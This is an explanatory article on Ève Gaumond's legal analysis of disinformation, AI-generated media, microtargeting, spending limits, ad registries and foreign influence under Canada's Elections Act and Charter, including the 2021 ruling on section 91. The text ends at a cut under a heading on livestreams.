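# Ève Gaumond on artificial intelligence, disinformation and the integrity of elections

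## Who Ève Gaumond is and the election rules at issue

Ève Gaumond is a Quebec lawyer and doctoral student at the Université de Montréal who studies how Canadian election law deals with online advertising, platform algorithms and media made with artificial intelligence. Since 2020 she has written and spoken about disinformation, which is falsehood spread deliberately for a political goal. (Misinformation is falsehood spread without intent to deceive.) Canada caps campaign spending, bars foreign money and requires large platforms to keep public records of political ads. Gaumond often asks how well such rules protect an election when much of the campaign happens online, and how much further Parliament could go without conflicting with the constitutional guarantee of free expression.

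Her training is in law and technology more than in elections. Her graduate work at Université Laval in Quebec City dealt with using AI to improve access to judicial information, according to *Eve Gaumond*, her contributor page at Lawfare, an American site about law and national security for which she occasionally writes. In the same years she was an affiliate of Obvia, a Quebec-based observatory on the societal impacts of AI and digital technology. By October 2024 she had joined the Barreau du Québec, the province's bar, and was working on a doctorate under the law professor Catherine Régis. Her thesis, which she has pursued alongside her work on elections, is about the responsible use of AI to prepare university students for problems such as climate change and the decline of democracy, according to the university biography *Eve Gaumond*.

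In autumn 2021, Gaumond was one of thirteen guest presenters at the Canadian Citizens' Assembly on Democratic Expression, where 42 randomly selected Canadians considered whether people who knowingly spread harmful disinformation online should face legal penalties. The Public Policy Forum reported in *Canadian Citizens' Assembly on Democratic Expression* (2022) that the members supported such penalties and unanimously endorsed 27 recommendations, including a review of the elections statute.

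The Forum, an Ottawa policy organisation, led that project. In the French record of a May 2026 parliamentary hearing (Comité permanent de la procédure et des affaires de la Chambre, *Témoignages*, 2026), Gaumond seems to describe the assembly as part of the work of Élections Québec, the province's election agency. *Pour une nouvelle vision de la Loi électorale* (2024) explains that Élections Québec held separate consultations on provincial election law between October 2023 and April 2024, with academics and a citizens' forum among the participants. Gaumond was probably listing two engagements that read as one in the transcript. She also mentioned teaching privacy law at Laval and consultations between Canada and the Netherlands on a global declaration about the integrity of online information.

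The English version of the same hearing, the Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs' *Evidence* (2026), mistranslates Gaumond's description of her research field. Speaking French, she gave it as the Canada Elections Act and "l'intégrité des élections en ligne", the integrity of elections online. The English version has the integrity of "electronic voting" instead, but her opening statement dealt with voter data, chatbots, influencers and platforms, not how people cast a ballot.

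### The five items

Gaumond's public record on elections consists mainly of these:

1. Gaumond's *Is Canadian Law Better Equipped to Handle Disinformation?* (2020), a Lawfare essay of 11 December comparing Canada with the United States.
2. The Canadian Bar Association's *Fighting disinformation by legal means* (2021), a podcast interview from 13 September, a week before a federal election.
3. CBA National's *Forget about Musk's citizenship, enforce the Canada Elections Act*, an opinion piece by Gaumond from early 2025 about Elon Musk, the owner of the platform X.
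4. CBA National's *How prepared is Canada for foreign election interference?*, an article from the April 2025 campaign that quotes Gaumond and two other academics.
5. Testimony to the Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs on 26 May 2026 about Bill C-25, which would amend the Canada Elections Act.

All five are legal argument or commentary. Gaumond ran no experiment or survey for any of them, and the figures on how much disinformation circulates come from others, chiefly research groups linked to McGill University in Montreal. The 2020 essay, for instance, relies on the Digital Democracy Project, a venture of McGill and the Public Policy Forum, for the finding that disinformation played no major role in the 2019 federal campaign. Readers can check the legal reasoning against statutes and rulings, but the reliability of the empirical claims depends on the studies behind them.

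Obvia does not appear to have published anything on elections under Gaumond's name. It issued an election briefing, *Disinformation, Microtargeting, and AI* (2025), but lists itself as the author. The closest link is Gaumond's doctoral supervisor, Régis, who co-wrote a newspaper article that Obvia cites for two of its recommendations: codes of conduct for parties that use AI, and a ban on misleading AI-generated content during campaigns.

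### How the technology reaches a voter

Microtargeting means showing a political message only to a narrow group that the advertiser selects using personal data. Party strategists use the traces people leave online to sort voters into segments and decide which message each segment should get. Obvia points out that this lets a party infer someone's political preferences without that person's knowledge. Rival campaigns and reporters can see and rebut a misleading television ad, but they may never come across one that appears only in the feeds of a few thousand chosen people.

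In 2020 FreedomWorks, an American non-profit working for Donald Trump's re-election, sponsored Facebook ads that paired pictures of the basketball player LeBron James with deceptive messages about mail-in voting. James had nothing to do with the ads, which targeted minority voters in swing states. Users had seen them hundreds of thousands of times before the Washington Post alerted Facebook, which took them down. The number of views doesn't show whether the ads changed any votes. Gaumond is careful about claiming such an effect in the best-known case, the political firm Cambridge Analytica's work for Trump in 2016, whose influence on the result remains highly contested.

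A recommender system, the software a platform uses to choose which posts each user sees and how prominently, can influence voters without any advertising. Platforms want people to stay and react, so they give more visibility to posts that provoke reactions. Obvia argues that this favours extreme material and feeds people opinions they already hold. Someone reading such a feed can misjudge how much support a candidate has, even if every post in it is true.

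For example, during Germany's election campaign in early 2025, Musk used X to promote Alice Weidel, co-leader of the far-right party Alternative for Germany, and hosted a live-streamed conversation with her. Gaumond reported in CBA National that researchers at the Atlantic Council and AlgorithmWatch found that this support significantly increased engagement (likes, replies and shares) for the party. Such a rise might come from a change to the ranking software or from the size of Musk's following, and the difference matters a good deal to a lawyer trying to prove an offence.

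In synthetic media, the content itself is false. A deepfake is realistic fake video, audio or imagery made with AI, while a cheapfake is a similar deception made with ordinary editing tools. Either can persuade a voter that a politician said or did something they didn't. In September 2021, Gaumond told the Canadian Bar Association that cheapfakes were common but that there was not yet a real example of election disinformation that depended on a deepfake.

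During the 2025 federal campaign, bots and some well-known Canadian accounts spread false claims that Prime Minister Mark Carney had ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, along with fake images that were probably AI-generated. Aengus Bridgman directs the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a partnership of McGill and the University of Toronto that monitors political information. He told CBA National during the campaign that such incidents were not meaningfully threatening the election. Early analyses after the vote, cited by Obvia, also suggested that AI-generated content had misled few voters.

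Synthetic text spreads differently, because AI systems reproduce what other AI systems have generated. In late March 2025, a rumour that the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre was worth more than $20 million went viral. It came from an obscure website of unverified AI-written articles. Other AI-written news sites repeated the figure, and popular chatbots then cited the original site as their source. A voter who asked a chatbot to check the rumour could therefore have been told it was true.

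### The Canada Elections Act and its enforcement

The Canada Elections Act governs federal elections. Its campaign rules determine who may spend money to influence voters, how much they may spend and what they must disclose. They cover parties, candidates and third parties, the legal term for any other person or group that campaigns or advertises. The law caps election spending so that wealth does not decide who is heard, an approach Canadian lawyers call the egalitarian model. Foreigners may voice an opinion about a Canadian election but generally may not spend money to promote or oppose a candidate, a party or its leader. Many of the other rules require disclosure, and Gaumond told the committee in 2026 that the statute rests in large part on the idea that transparency favours integrity.

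Two offices apply the Canada Elections Act. The Chief Electoral Officer heads Elections Canada, the agency that runs the vote and administers the rules. The Commissioner of Canada Elections investigates suspected offences. For example, the commissioner dismissed a complaint from the 2021 campaign about a video that the Liberal candidate Chrystia Freeland had shared and that Twitter had labelled as manipulated media. The commissioner can also require testimony under oath, and some lawyers think the safeguards are too weak. Gerald Chipeur, who appeared before the Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs alongside Gaumond, wanted the judicial review in section 510.01 of the Act to apply to all of the commissioner's investigatory powers.

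Parliament adapted the statute to online campaigning with the Elections Modernization Act of 2018. Russian interference in the 2016 American election had alarmed the government, and the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's electronic intelligence agency, thought several hacktivist groups would very likely use cyber tools to try to influence the 2019 federal vote. In Ontario's 2018 provincial election, a conservative group, Ontario Proud, had used social media to attack the governing Liberals, and some people worried that the same would happen at the federal level.

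The 2018 law tightened the limits on what third parties could spend on advertising and banned them from taking foreign funds. It also prohibited platforms from selling election ads to foreign buyers. Large platforms had to publish a registry of any partisan and election ads they ran during the pre-election and election periods. Parliament also narrowed the offence of making false statements about candidates, which had existed in some form since 1908. An Ontario court struck that provision down in February 2021, two months after Gaumond wrote that a legal challenge was unlikely to succeed.

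### The Charter and the Oakes test

That ruling was possible because section 2(b) of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms guarantees freedom of expression, and nearly every rule described above limits what people may say or pay to publicize. The Charter binds governments, not private companies, so X may remove a post for almost any reason, but a statute ordering the removal must withstand any Charter challenge in court.

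A judge begins by asking whether the restricted activity has expressive content at all. If it does, the judge considers whether something about its method or location, such as a threat of violence, takes it outside the Charter's protection, and then whether the law really limits it. Gaumond observes that these questions are seldom contentious and that courts usually find an infringement. The real dispute is over whether the government can justify the limit in a free and democratic society. For that, courts use the Oakes test, which takes its name from the Supreme Court of Canada's 1986 decision in R. v. Oakes and has four steps:

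1. The law must pursue a pressing and substantial objective.
2. The law must have a rational connection to that objective.
3. The law must impair the right as little as possible.
4. The law's benefits must outweigh its harmful effects.

A law has to pass all four. The objective of a cap on third-party advertising, for example, is to stop the richest groups from drowning out everyone else, and a spending limit is obviously connected to that objective. The impairment is partial, since a group may still advertise up to the cap and speak as much as it likes by means that cost nothing. The last step is to weigh the benefit of a fairer contest against the loss of advertising that voters never see. The Supreme Court upheld third-party limits in Harper. Chipeur told the committee that he personally disagreed with the decision, but that he and Parliament both had to live with it.

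Courts tend to defer to Parliament on a law's objective, and careful drafting can usually secure the rational connection. Minimal impairment is harder to satisfy, because a challenger needs only to point to a milder measure that would achieve the objective. For online political advertising, a challenger can nearly always argue that Parliament could make advertisers disclose a practice instead of banning it.

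## What Canadian law can ban: false statements and microtargeted ads

In October 2020 the American journalist Emily Bazelon suggested in the New York Times Magazine that the United States might need to rethink how it protects free speech. American courts presume that the First Amendment protects even false statements on public issues, on the theory that truth does best in an open market of ideas. Bazelon noted that Europe, Canada and New Zealand take a different view of free speech and don't seem to have as large a disinformation crisis. When she discussed the article on an online show, one of the hosts, Benjamin Wittes, asked whether there was evidence that those countries handle the problem better. Gaumond was watching, and wrote her December 2020 Lawfare essay to answer the question for Canada.

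She concluded that Canada did have less electoral disinformation than the United States. The 2019 federal campaign had gone fairly well, and New Brunswick, British Columbia and Saskatchewan had all voted in autumn 2020 without reports of a major incident. (Reporters and researchers probably watch Saskatchewan less closely than they watch an American Senate race, so the absence of reports is weak evidence.) But nearly every American conspiracy theory spread to Canada, and Quebec, where Gaumond was writing, had many activists for QAnon, the pro-Trump conspiracy movement.

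Gaumond found very little evidence that speech law was responsible for the difference, because so much else differs between the two countries. No mainstream Canadian politician behaved like Donald Trump. Russia may care less about Saskatchewan than about Washington, and winner-take-all American politics raises the stakes. The Digital Democracy Project credited Canadians' relatively high trust in traditional news, the marginal role of hyperpartisan outlets and fairly low ideological polarization. A comparison of two countries can't show which of these matters most. But Gaumond thought there was almost certainly some link between Canada's stricter campaign finance rules and its healthier elections.

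### The media ecosystem

By September 2021 Gaumond was arguing that people blame technology too readily. In her interview with the Canadian Bar Association, she cited Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor who traces the American crisis mainly to an increasingly polarized media system. Benkler describes a feedback loop in which a politician or news outlet starts a false story and social media amplifies it. The claim of widespread voter fraud in 2020, for example, came from the president and circulated mostly through the mass media.

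Her Canadian example was the video that Chrystia Freeland shared on Twitter during the 2021 campaign. A McGill University project on election misinformation found that nearly two thirds of respondents who had heard of the tweet had heard of it through traditional media. That figure measures how people learned of the tweet, not how many it misled. Many news reports presumably mentioned that Twitter had labelled the video as manipulated, and people who heard about it that way were less likely to be misled by it. The example also only partly fits Benkler's loop, because a politician started the story, but on social media, and the press covered it afterwards.

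Gaumond also thought fears about bots were overblown. She cited the Digital Democracy Project's estimate that bots produced 0.3% of the tweets during the 2019 campaign. That figure doesn't measure how many people read the tweets, but with a share that small, bots would have needed an unusually large audience to matter much.

If politicians and broadcasters start many of the false stories, rules for platforms alone won't address the source. Gaumond therefore recommended education, support for journalism and up-to-date campaign finance rules. She was more hesitant about banning speech, though she made an exception for some lies about candidates.

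### Lies that Parliament can ban

Bazelon thought laws like France's, which allow the removal of false information at election time, deserved consideration. Gaumond thought the Canadian constitution would not permit anything so broad, and she relied mainly on the Supreme Court's 1992 decision in R. v. Zundel.

The neo-Nazi Ernst Zundel distributed pamphlets, including "Did Six Million Really Die?" Prosecutors charged him under section 181 of the Criminal Code, which set a prison term of up to two years for wilfully publishing news the publisher knew was false and likely to injure a public interest. The Supreme Court struck the section down. Justice Beverley McLachlin wrote that even a deliberate falsehood can have social value. Her examples were a doctor who might exaggerate an epidemic to persuade people to get inoculated, and Salman Rushdie's *The Satanic Verses*, which many Muslim societies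 regarded as a deliberate lie about the Prophet. The court also warned that majorities tend to treat their own opinions as facts, so a ban on falsehood can easily become a ban on minority views.

Gaumond read the decision as a guide to writing a narrower law. The objections to section 181 are much weaker when a lie has no social value and a court can easily establish the truth. Judges are badly placed to settle a dispute about a complex historical event, but they can determine where Barack Obama was born by looking at his birth certificate. She thought a law against knowingly spreading that kind of falsehood might well be allowed under the Charter, though it never would be under the First Amendment.

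This is an inference from a case about what Parliament cannot do. Gaumond supported it with a 2007 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on false or misleading tobacco promotion. The analogy is limited because courts protect political speech much more strongly than they protect cigarette advertising.

Section 91 of the Government of Canada's *Canada Elections Act* (2019) roughly follows her road map. It forbids certain false statements during an election period if the speaker intends to affect the result. Some concern crime, such as a claim that a candidate has committed an offence or is under investigation for one. The others concern citizenship, place of birth, education, professional qualifications or membership in a group. The section protects candidates, party leaders and public figures associated with a party, and a violation could bring a $50,000 fine or five years in prison.

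The older version, in the *Canada Elections Act* (2003), covered any false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct. Parliament's 2018 rewrite therefore covered fewer subjects but protected more people. It also dropped the word "knowingly", which had limited the offence to people who knew that what they published was false.

Gaumond found no sign that the new version deterred anyone. Andrew Scheer, the Conservative leader in 2019, had presented himself as a former licensed insurance broker. A newspaper challenged the claim on 28 September, about a month before the vote, and two days later Scheer admitted that he had worked in the industry for only six or seven months and left before getting a licence. Nobody prosecuted him. Gaumond called his conduct arguably punishable, though a prosecutor would have needed to show that he made the claim during the election period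 and intended it to affect the result. She also cautioned against reading too much into the case, because the press had corrected the record and the story faded within about a week.

Another 2019 incident fits the wording of section 91 more closely. The Conservatives' communications director wrongly claimed on Twitter that Justin Trudeau was under police investigation (Gee, 2021, *Can the Government Prohibit the Spread of Falsehoods in an Election?*). Gaumond writes that by December 2020, prosecutors had not charged anyone under the new wording.

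### The 2021 ruling

Gaumond predicted that a legal challenge to section 91 would probably fail. Three months earlier, the Ontario Superior Court had heard one from the Canadian Constitution Foundation, a charity that litigates over rights and freedoms. The foundation, supported by the writers' group PEN Canada, asked the court to invalidate section 91(1) and won on 19 February 2021. Law Times' *Superior Court rules federal election misinformation law unconstitutional* (2021) identifies the judge as Justice Breese Davies.

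The attorney general accepted that section 91(1) limited free expression, and the foundation accepted that protecting elections from false information was a pressing and substantial objective. The attorney general also conceded that the section would be unjustifiable if it covered people who didn't know their statements were false. The judge therefore had to decide whether the section covered those people now that the word "knowingly" had been removed.

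The government argued that the word had been redundant and that the section still implied a requirement of knowledge. Gee explains that the judge looked first at the text. Section 91(1) required an intention to affect the election, but a person can have that intention while sincerely believing a false story. Other offences in the Canada Elections Act expressly required knowledge. Section 408(1), for instance, forbids a party leader to give the Chief Electoral Officer information "that the leader knows is false or misleading". Since Parliament spelled out the requirement elsewhere, it probably left it out of section 91(1) deliberately.

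The parliamentary record didn't help the government's case. Conservative members had proposed keeping "knowingly", and the committee rejected the amendment after the elections commissioner's general counsel advised that the intention requirement already implied knowledge of falsity. A Privy Council Office adviser had also worried that a judge might read "knowingly" to mean that the accused must know they were breaking that part of the Act. The court found this legally wrong and "potentially misleading".

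Finally, the commissioner's director of investigations swore that the section covered only knowing falsehoods, but added that it could also apply to someone reckless, who recognizes that a statement may be false and makes it anyway. Because recklessness falls short of knowledge, this evidence undercut the government's own interpretation. The judge held that section 91(1) reached people who spread falsehoods unknowingly and therefore failed minimal impairment, and declared it invalid with immediate effect.

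To illustrate the problem, Gaumond later described a voter who believes Scheer's account of his career and repeats it on Facebook while urging friends to vote for him. She called the danger very theoretical because the commissioner's office had said it would not pursue such people. But that was only an enforcement policy, and the statute still allowed prosecution.

The ruling leaves open whether Parliament may punish deliberate lies about candidates. The judge gave some support to such a law by saying that deliberate election falsehoods deserve less protection than other political speech. The ruling therefore doesn't undermine Gaumond's reading of Zundel. Her essay discussed a law against *knowingly* false statements, but she seems to have overlooked that section 91 was no longer limited to those.

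### What Parliament did next

A month later, Gaumond (2021) acknowledged the failed prediction in *Why a Canadian Law Prohibiting False Statements ... Was Found Unconstitutional* and warned that restoring one word might not be enough. She asked whether the section should stop protecting public figures who aren't candidates or leaders, whether phrases such as "committed an offence" were too vague, and whether satire needed an exception like the one in the rule against impersonating politicians. She also noted that nobody had been convicted under section 91 or its predecessors in more than a century, and questioned whether a ban was the best tool.

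By September she was more favourable. She told the Canadian Bar Association that Parliament should follow the judge's guidance and re-enact a similar provision, which could be a guard rail even if prosecutors rarely used it. She said this could not happen before the election a week later, although she knew that the government's budget had included plans for such a change.

Parliament had already made the change. The government chose not to appeal, and on 12 May 2021 the responsible minister presented a short amendment to a Senate committee. According to the Government of Canada's *Study of Bill C-30* (2021), the ruling applied only in Ontario and left uncertainty about the rest of the country, so the government wanted to amend the law quickly, before another vote. The amendment was part of the Government of Canada's *Budget Implementation Act, 2021, No. 1* (2021), which received royal assent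 on 29 June. Gee dates the change to May, when the bill was still before Parliament. Amendments to the Canada Elections Act normally cannot apply to an election for six months unless the Chief Electoral Officer gives notice that preparations are complete. Section 362 of the Budget Implementation Act waived that delay, so the amended offence applied to the September 2021 campaign.

In the Government of Canada's *Canada Elections Act* (2000), section 91(1) is unchanged, but Parliament added "knowingly" to the two provisions that make a breach an offence, one for persons and one for entities. That should satisfy the court, since the judge had looked for a knowledge requirement in both the prohibition and the offence and found none. Parliament didn't take up Gaumond's other questions. Public figures remain covered, the wording about offences is the same and section 91 still has no exception for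 satire. Bill C-25, enacted as the Government of Canada's *Strong and Free Elections Act* (2026), didn't reword the section either.

The restored knowledge requirement makes the law easier to defend but harder to enforce. A candidate who invents a professional licence knows the claim is false. A party official who repeats a rumour about a police investigation may not know whether it is true, and the thousands of supporters who pass it on probably believe it. Section 91 can punish people who knowingly start or repeat a false story, but it does little about those who spread it without knowing it is false.

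### Takedown laws

Some governments make platforms responsible instead. Germany's NetzDG, which took effect in 2018, required them to remove obviously illegal content within 24 hours of a complaint. Gaumond told the Canadian Bar Association that this content included Holocaust denial, insults and malicious gossip. In 2021, the Canadian government was considering a similar system for online hate, but she was not sure it was the right approach.

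She thought the main difficulty was deciding what should be removed. The mechanics were less of a problem, since notice-and-takedown systems already work for intellectual property claims. Her example was again *The Satanic Verses*, which some societies condemn as a lie and others protect as literature. Critics of the NetzDG also feared that it would help countries such as China justify their own controls on speech. In Canada, experts on technology-facilitated violence warned that the hate proposal could hurt the people it was meant to protect. For example, platforms might remove queer people's posts as pornography, and flagged material could reach the federal police.

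Gaumond's support for section 91 is consistent with this objection. The section covers a short list of facts that documents can usually settle, and a court decides after hearing the accused. A platform with 24 hours to judge malicious gossip has neither advantage. If it fears a penalty for leaving illegal posts up, the safest choice is to delete any post that might be illegal.

### A ban on microtargeted political ads

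A ban on microtargeting would restrict how advertisers deliver a message, whether or not the message is true. Michael Pal, an election law scholar at the University of Ottawa, had asked on a podcast whether Canada should forbid advertisers to aim political ads at racist people. Gaumond treated his question as a thought experiment and worked through how a court might respond.

The LeBron James ads of 2020, which targeted minority voters with deceptive messages about mail-in voting, show why someone might want to ban microtargeted political ads. Journalists at Britain's Channel 4 examined data on almost 200 million American voters and reported that Trump's 2016 campaign, working with Cambridge Analytica, had used microtargeted ads to discourage minority voters, especially Black voters, from voting. Suppose a Canadian group ran ads like the LeBron James ones and Parliament responded by outlawing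 all microtargeted political advertising.

A court would almost certainly find that the ban limited free expression, so the government would have to justify it under the Oakes test.

Gaumond expected the government to pass the first step easily, because keeping elections fair and protecting minorities from discriminatory advertising are important aims. She thought a carefully drafted law would probably also pass the second step, rational connection. The connection is clear enough in the LeBron James case, because a ban on targeting would stop the sponsor from choosing minority voters as the audience.

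She thought the law would fail at minimal impairment because a total ban would also stop a party from telling fishers about its fisheries policy, or students about tuition. Parliament could address the discrimination with narrower measures. It could require advertisers to disclose the audience for each ad, as Pal had proposed, and rely on publicity to deter discriminatory targeting. Journalists and rival campaigns could then find out if an advertiser had selected "Jew haters" as its audience. American legislators had put a similar disclosure rule in the proposed Honest Ads Act, which they designed to comply with the First Amendment. Parliament could also use privacy law to restrict the personal data that makes such targeting possible.

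Punishing the lie is now another alternative for dealing with the LeBron James ads. Under Bill C-25, it is an offence for someone who intends to affect an election to publish statements about how to vote that they know are false, whoever the audience is. A challenger could point to that offence and ask why Parliament also needed to ban truthful targeted ads.

Gaumond didn't work through the final step, weighing the law's benefits against its harms, because she expected the law to fail at an earlier one. The government would probably struggle at this step too. The law would certainly harm expression, especially for small campaigns that can't afford to advertise to everyone. Its benefit would depend on how much microtargeting changes votes, which is still disputed even in the case of Cambridge Analytica. Gaumond limited her prediction to a country that was "not facing a major problem on this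 front", so good evidence of serious harm in a Canadian election could change the analysis.

The case for a ban is stronger than this suggests, partly because disclosure may not work well enough to replace one. A public record of the audience might have exposed the LeBron James ads sooner, but somebody would still have had to check it. Shame also does little to deter a group that has no reputation to protect or that disappears after the vote.

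Parliament could also write a narrower law. Pal asked about discriminatory targeting, and Gaumond's objection is strongest against a ban on all microtargeting. A ban on targeting voters by race or religion would still allow most political advertising, including the ads for fishers and students. Parliament would need to define the banned targeting carefully, because advertisers can use postal codes or musical tastes as substitutes for race, and a community organization may have a good reason to address its own members.

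A more recent case gives the government another argument. In March 2025 the Supreme Court struck down Ontario's limits on third-party political advertising in the year before an election period. Schmitz (2025), in *Split SCC strikes down 3rd-party political ad spending limits*, reports that the court divided 5–4 and that the majority relied on section 3 of the Charter, which guarantees the right to vote. Mondaq's commentary *Supreme Court of Canada Strikes Down Ontario's Third Party Ad Spending Limits* interprets the decision to mean that voters need the opportunity to hear and weigh diverse views. A government could argue that microtargeting denies them this opportunity, because rivals can't answer an ad they never see. But the case had nothing to do with microtargeting, and the majority used the right to vote to strike down a restriction on political advertising. A court could just as easily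 say that a ban on targeted ads would leave some voters with fewer views to weigh.

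## Money and platforms: spending limits, ad registries and Elon Musk's X

Gaumond's doubts about banning speech led her to look at spending. In her 2021 interview with the Canadian Bar Association, she argued that the law should let people say what they want but stop them from spending millions of dollars to make sure everyone sees it. She also objected to paid microtargeting that Elections Canada doesn't oversee. Spending rules have a practical advantage over bans on falsehood because officials can enforce them by examining invoices, without deciding what is true.

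### Spending caps and cheap ads

Canada's egalitarian model already limits paid reach through spending caps. Gaumond's main example is Canada Proud, the national offshoot of Ontario Proud, which set out to defeat the Liberals in 2019. It spent C$123,000 on political Facebook ads, about four times as much as any other third-party advertiser, but was less successful than Ontario Proud had been the year before. Gaumond thought the caps and the new ad registry might have contributed, but acknowledged she had no direct evidence.

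There are other explanations. Canada Proud focused on rousing conservative-minded voters instead of persuading undecided ones, and a national election has different leaders and issues from an Ontario one. A cap restrains a group only if it would otherwise have spent more, and the Facebook figure doesn't show that Canada Proud came close to its limit.

According to *How social media shaped the 2025 Canadian election* (2025), a study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), Canada Proud ran more than 1,400 Facebook and Instagram ads between January and mid-March 2025. The ads cost between $208,000 and $278,684, and all of them targeted Mark Carney. The group stopped buying ads when the campaign began, which DFRLab attributes to Canada's strict rules on third-party advertising.

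The rules changed what the group paid for, but it could still get around them in two ways. It could spend freely early in the year, because Carney called the election in March, months before the regulated pre-election period would have begun. Once the campaign started, its 1.4 million followers could keep circulating the same misleading stories for free as screenshots and commentary.

Gaumond herself thought the existing spending caps no longer made much difference because online ads are so cheap. If an online ad costs a tenth as much per viewer as a television ad, a group that moves its whole budget from television to online ads can reach ten times as many people without breaking the law.

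Michael Pal, the Ottawa election law scholar, has proposed one spending limit for traditional media and another for online advertising. Gaumond found the idea promising. It would stop groups from spending their entire allowance on the cheapest medium, though Parliament would have to decide which limit applies to a broadcaster's streaming service. It could also hurt small groups, which may only be able to afford online advertising. After the Supreme Court struck down Ontario's pre-election limits in 2025, a government would need good evidence to defend a new cap.

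Pal also wants platforms to check who is paying. The existing ban on foreign buyers is hard to enforce. Gaumond suggested that Facebook could refuse payment in foreign currency and require a Canadian address. Those checks would catch careless buyers but do little against a foreign funder who uses a Canadian intermediary, and they might turn away Canadian citizens who live abroad.

Cryptocurrency makes the payer even harder to identify. Bill C-65, an earlier attempt to amend the Canada Elections Act, contained provisions on untraceable ad purchases. It would also have barred parties, candidates and others from accepting contributions in cryptocurrency or through prepaid payment products. Parliament didn't pass it before the 2025 election. Gaumond told CBA National that the bill "would have made a difference", and that she expected some foreign money to reach third parties through crypto.

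Her example was the trade in dormant Facebook groups with thousands of members, which sellers offer on crypto websites. During the campaign, the Media Ecosystem Observatory noticed that a former buy-and-sell group had begun promoting "racial purity" and Canada's absorption into the United States as a 51st state. Someone seemed to have bought and renamed it. Aengus Bridgman, the Observatory's director, considered the case isolated and moderate in scale. A ban on crypto contributions, which Bill C-25 later took up, wouldn't by itself cover such a purchase, because a person who buys a group with their own money isn't contributing to anyone.

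### What an ad registry shows

Gaumond values the ad registry because spending limits are hard to enforce if nobody can see the ads. The Canada Elections Act requires a platform to keep a registry if it sells advertising space to parties, their registered associations, nomination contestants, candidates or third parties that have to register, and if its traffic passes a threshold. The threshold is an average of 3 million visits a month from Canadian users for a platform mainly in English, 1 million for one mainly in French and 100,000 for one in any other language.

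The platform must publish a copy of each ad and the name of the agent who authorized it. It must keep the entry up until two years after the election, then retain the information for another five years.

Gaumond thought this was too little. She wanted the registry to show how many views each ad received, as well as the audience disclosure Pal had proposed. The statute doesn't require the registry to show an ad's price either. Reporters knew in 2021 that the Liberals had outspent the other four major parties combined on Facebook and Instagram, and the 2025 estimate for Canada Proud came from Meta's ad library. Both figures depended on Meta publishing more than Canadian law requires, which it could stop doing.

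She also hoped that better registries would expose ads bought by foreigners. More detail helps only if the ad is in the registry, and the statutory list of buyers doesn't include a foreigner who buys an ad without registering. In 2025, for example, a network of cryptocurrency scammers bought ads that imitated Canadian news outlets, some with deepfakes of Carney. Nearly all of these ads were classified as "non-political", so they didn't readily appear in Meta's library. DFRLab reports that investigators often came across them in their own Facebook feeds and had no way to find out who was behind them.

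Google avoided the registry by deciding not to carry political ads during the 2019 pre-election and election periods, arguing that its advertising system made a registry technically impossible. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, the company told MPs that automated systems and trained staff would enforce the decision. It had already stopped hosting political ads in Maryland because of a similar state law, and American judges cited that withdrawal when they found the Maryland law unconstitutional. Canada kept its rule, and Gaumond expected it to survive because the country's Supreme Court has repeatedly accepted strict regulation of political advertising.

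Companies that refuse election ads must still monitor their platforms, according to Elections Canada guidance reported by Hemmadi (2019). Under that guidance, which is directly relevant to X, they could face investigation and prosecution if such ads appeared without a registry.

In 2019, Twitter, as X was then called, announced in *Providing clarity on political advertising in Canada* that it would refuse regulated political ads from 30 June until the start of the campaign, while it built the necessary systems. It would then accept them and publish them in a transparency centre, along with information on spending and targeting. By early 2025, Gaumond wrote, X no longer had a registry.

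### Why not revoke Musk's citizenship?

In January 2025, Charlie Angus, then a New Democratic MP from northern Ontario, wrote to the Chief Electoral Officer about possible interference by Musk and X in the coming election (Angus, 2025). The next month, a petition asked the prime minister to revoke Musk's Canadian citizenship, on the grounds that he had used his wealth to influence Canadian elections and had joined a foreign government that was trying to erase Canada's sovereignty. About 370,000 people signed it.

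Gaumond answered the petition in CBA National. Musk is a Canadian citizen because his mother was born in Regina, Saskatchewan, and Canada revokes citizenship only from people who obtained it unlawfully. She warned that once a country treats revocation as a punishment for bad behaviour, a government can use it against opponents and minorities. She compared the idea to Trump's attempt to restrict birthright citizenship in the United States, since both treat citizenship as a privilege.

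In *Can Canada revoke Elon Musk’s citizenship?*, immigration lawyers Bart and Morrissey (2025) reach the same legal conclusion. The Citizenship Act permits revocation for fraud, false representation or knowing concealment, and the petition alleged none of these. The lawyers also suggest that the Canada Elections Act might better address the petitioners' concerns, which was Gaumond's main point.

### The foreign influence offence

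Section 282.4 of that Act forbids certain foreigners to "unduly influence" voters. In the version that the Government of Canada lists for the 2025 election, a foreign individual is someone who lives outside Canada and is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. Musk is a Canadian citizen, so this definition excludes him. Gaumond relied instead on a paragraph covering "a foreign government or an agent or mandatary of a foreign government", which has no exception for citizens. Musk was then in charge of DOGE, the body Trump set up to cut the American government's costs.

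The argument fits the wording, but a court could still reject it. Musk's lawyers would say that he was an agent for cutting American spending and that his views on Canadian politics were his own. Charging X instead would be harder, because the section covers a foreign company only if it does no business in Canada or if its primary purpose there during the campaign is to influence voters, and X sells advertising and subscriptions to Canadians all year. Parliament has since changed the test. The current text from the Government of Canada omits "agent or mandatary" and uses definitions from a statute on foreign interference, so a prosecutor today would have to start from those definitions.

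Gaumond's rule of thumb for undue influence is whether money is involved. On that basis, Musk could not run a sweepstakes to encourage votes for Pierre Poilievre, pay canvassers or buy ads for the Conservatives, but he could endorse the party freely. She wrote that his speech at the Alternative for Germany's campaign launch, his post that only the party could save Germany and his newspaper article praising it would have been legal in Canada, as Barack Obama's endorsements of Justin Trudeau were. Section 282.4(3) protects people who only express an opinion or encourage a vote.

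The rule of thumb works in most of these cases, but the statute differs from it in two ways. An influencer who spends nothing still breaks the law if anything they do to influence a voter is itself an offence. The exception for broadcasting or publishing an interview, speech or commentary, meanwhile, applies "regardless of the expense incurred".

Gaumond probably overstated the restrictions when she wrote that Musk could not buy ads on topics strongly associated with the Conservatives, such as the carbon tax. The undue-influence offence covers expenses incurred to "directly promote or oppose" a party, leader or candidate, and an ad about a tax may do so only indirectly. A separate provision bans election advertising by foreign third parties, but individual Canadian citizens fall outside its definition of that term. Musk is a citizen, so he could perhaps have bought such ads under the ordinary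 rules for Canadian third parties, including registration and the spending cap.

### Livestreams

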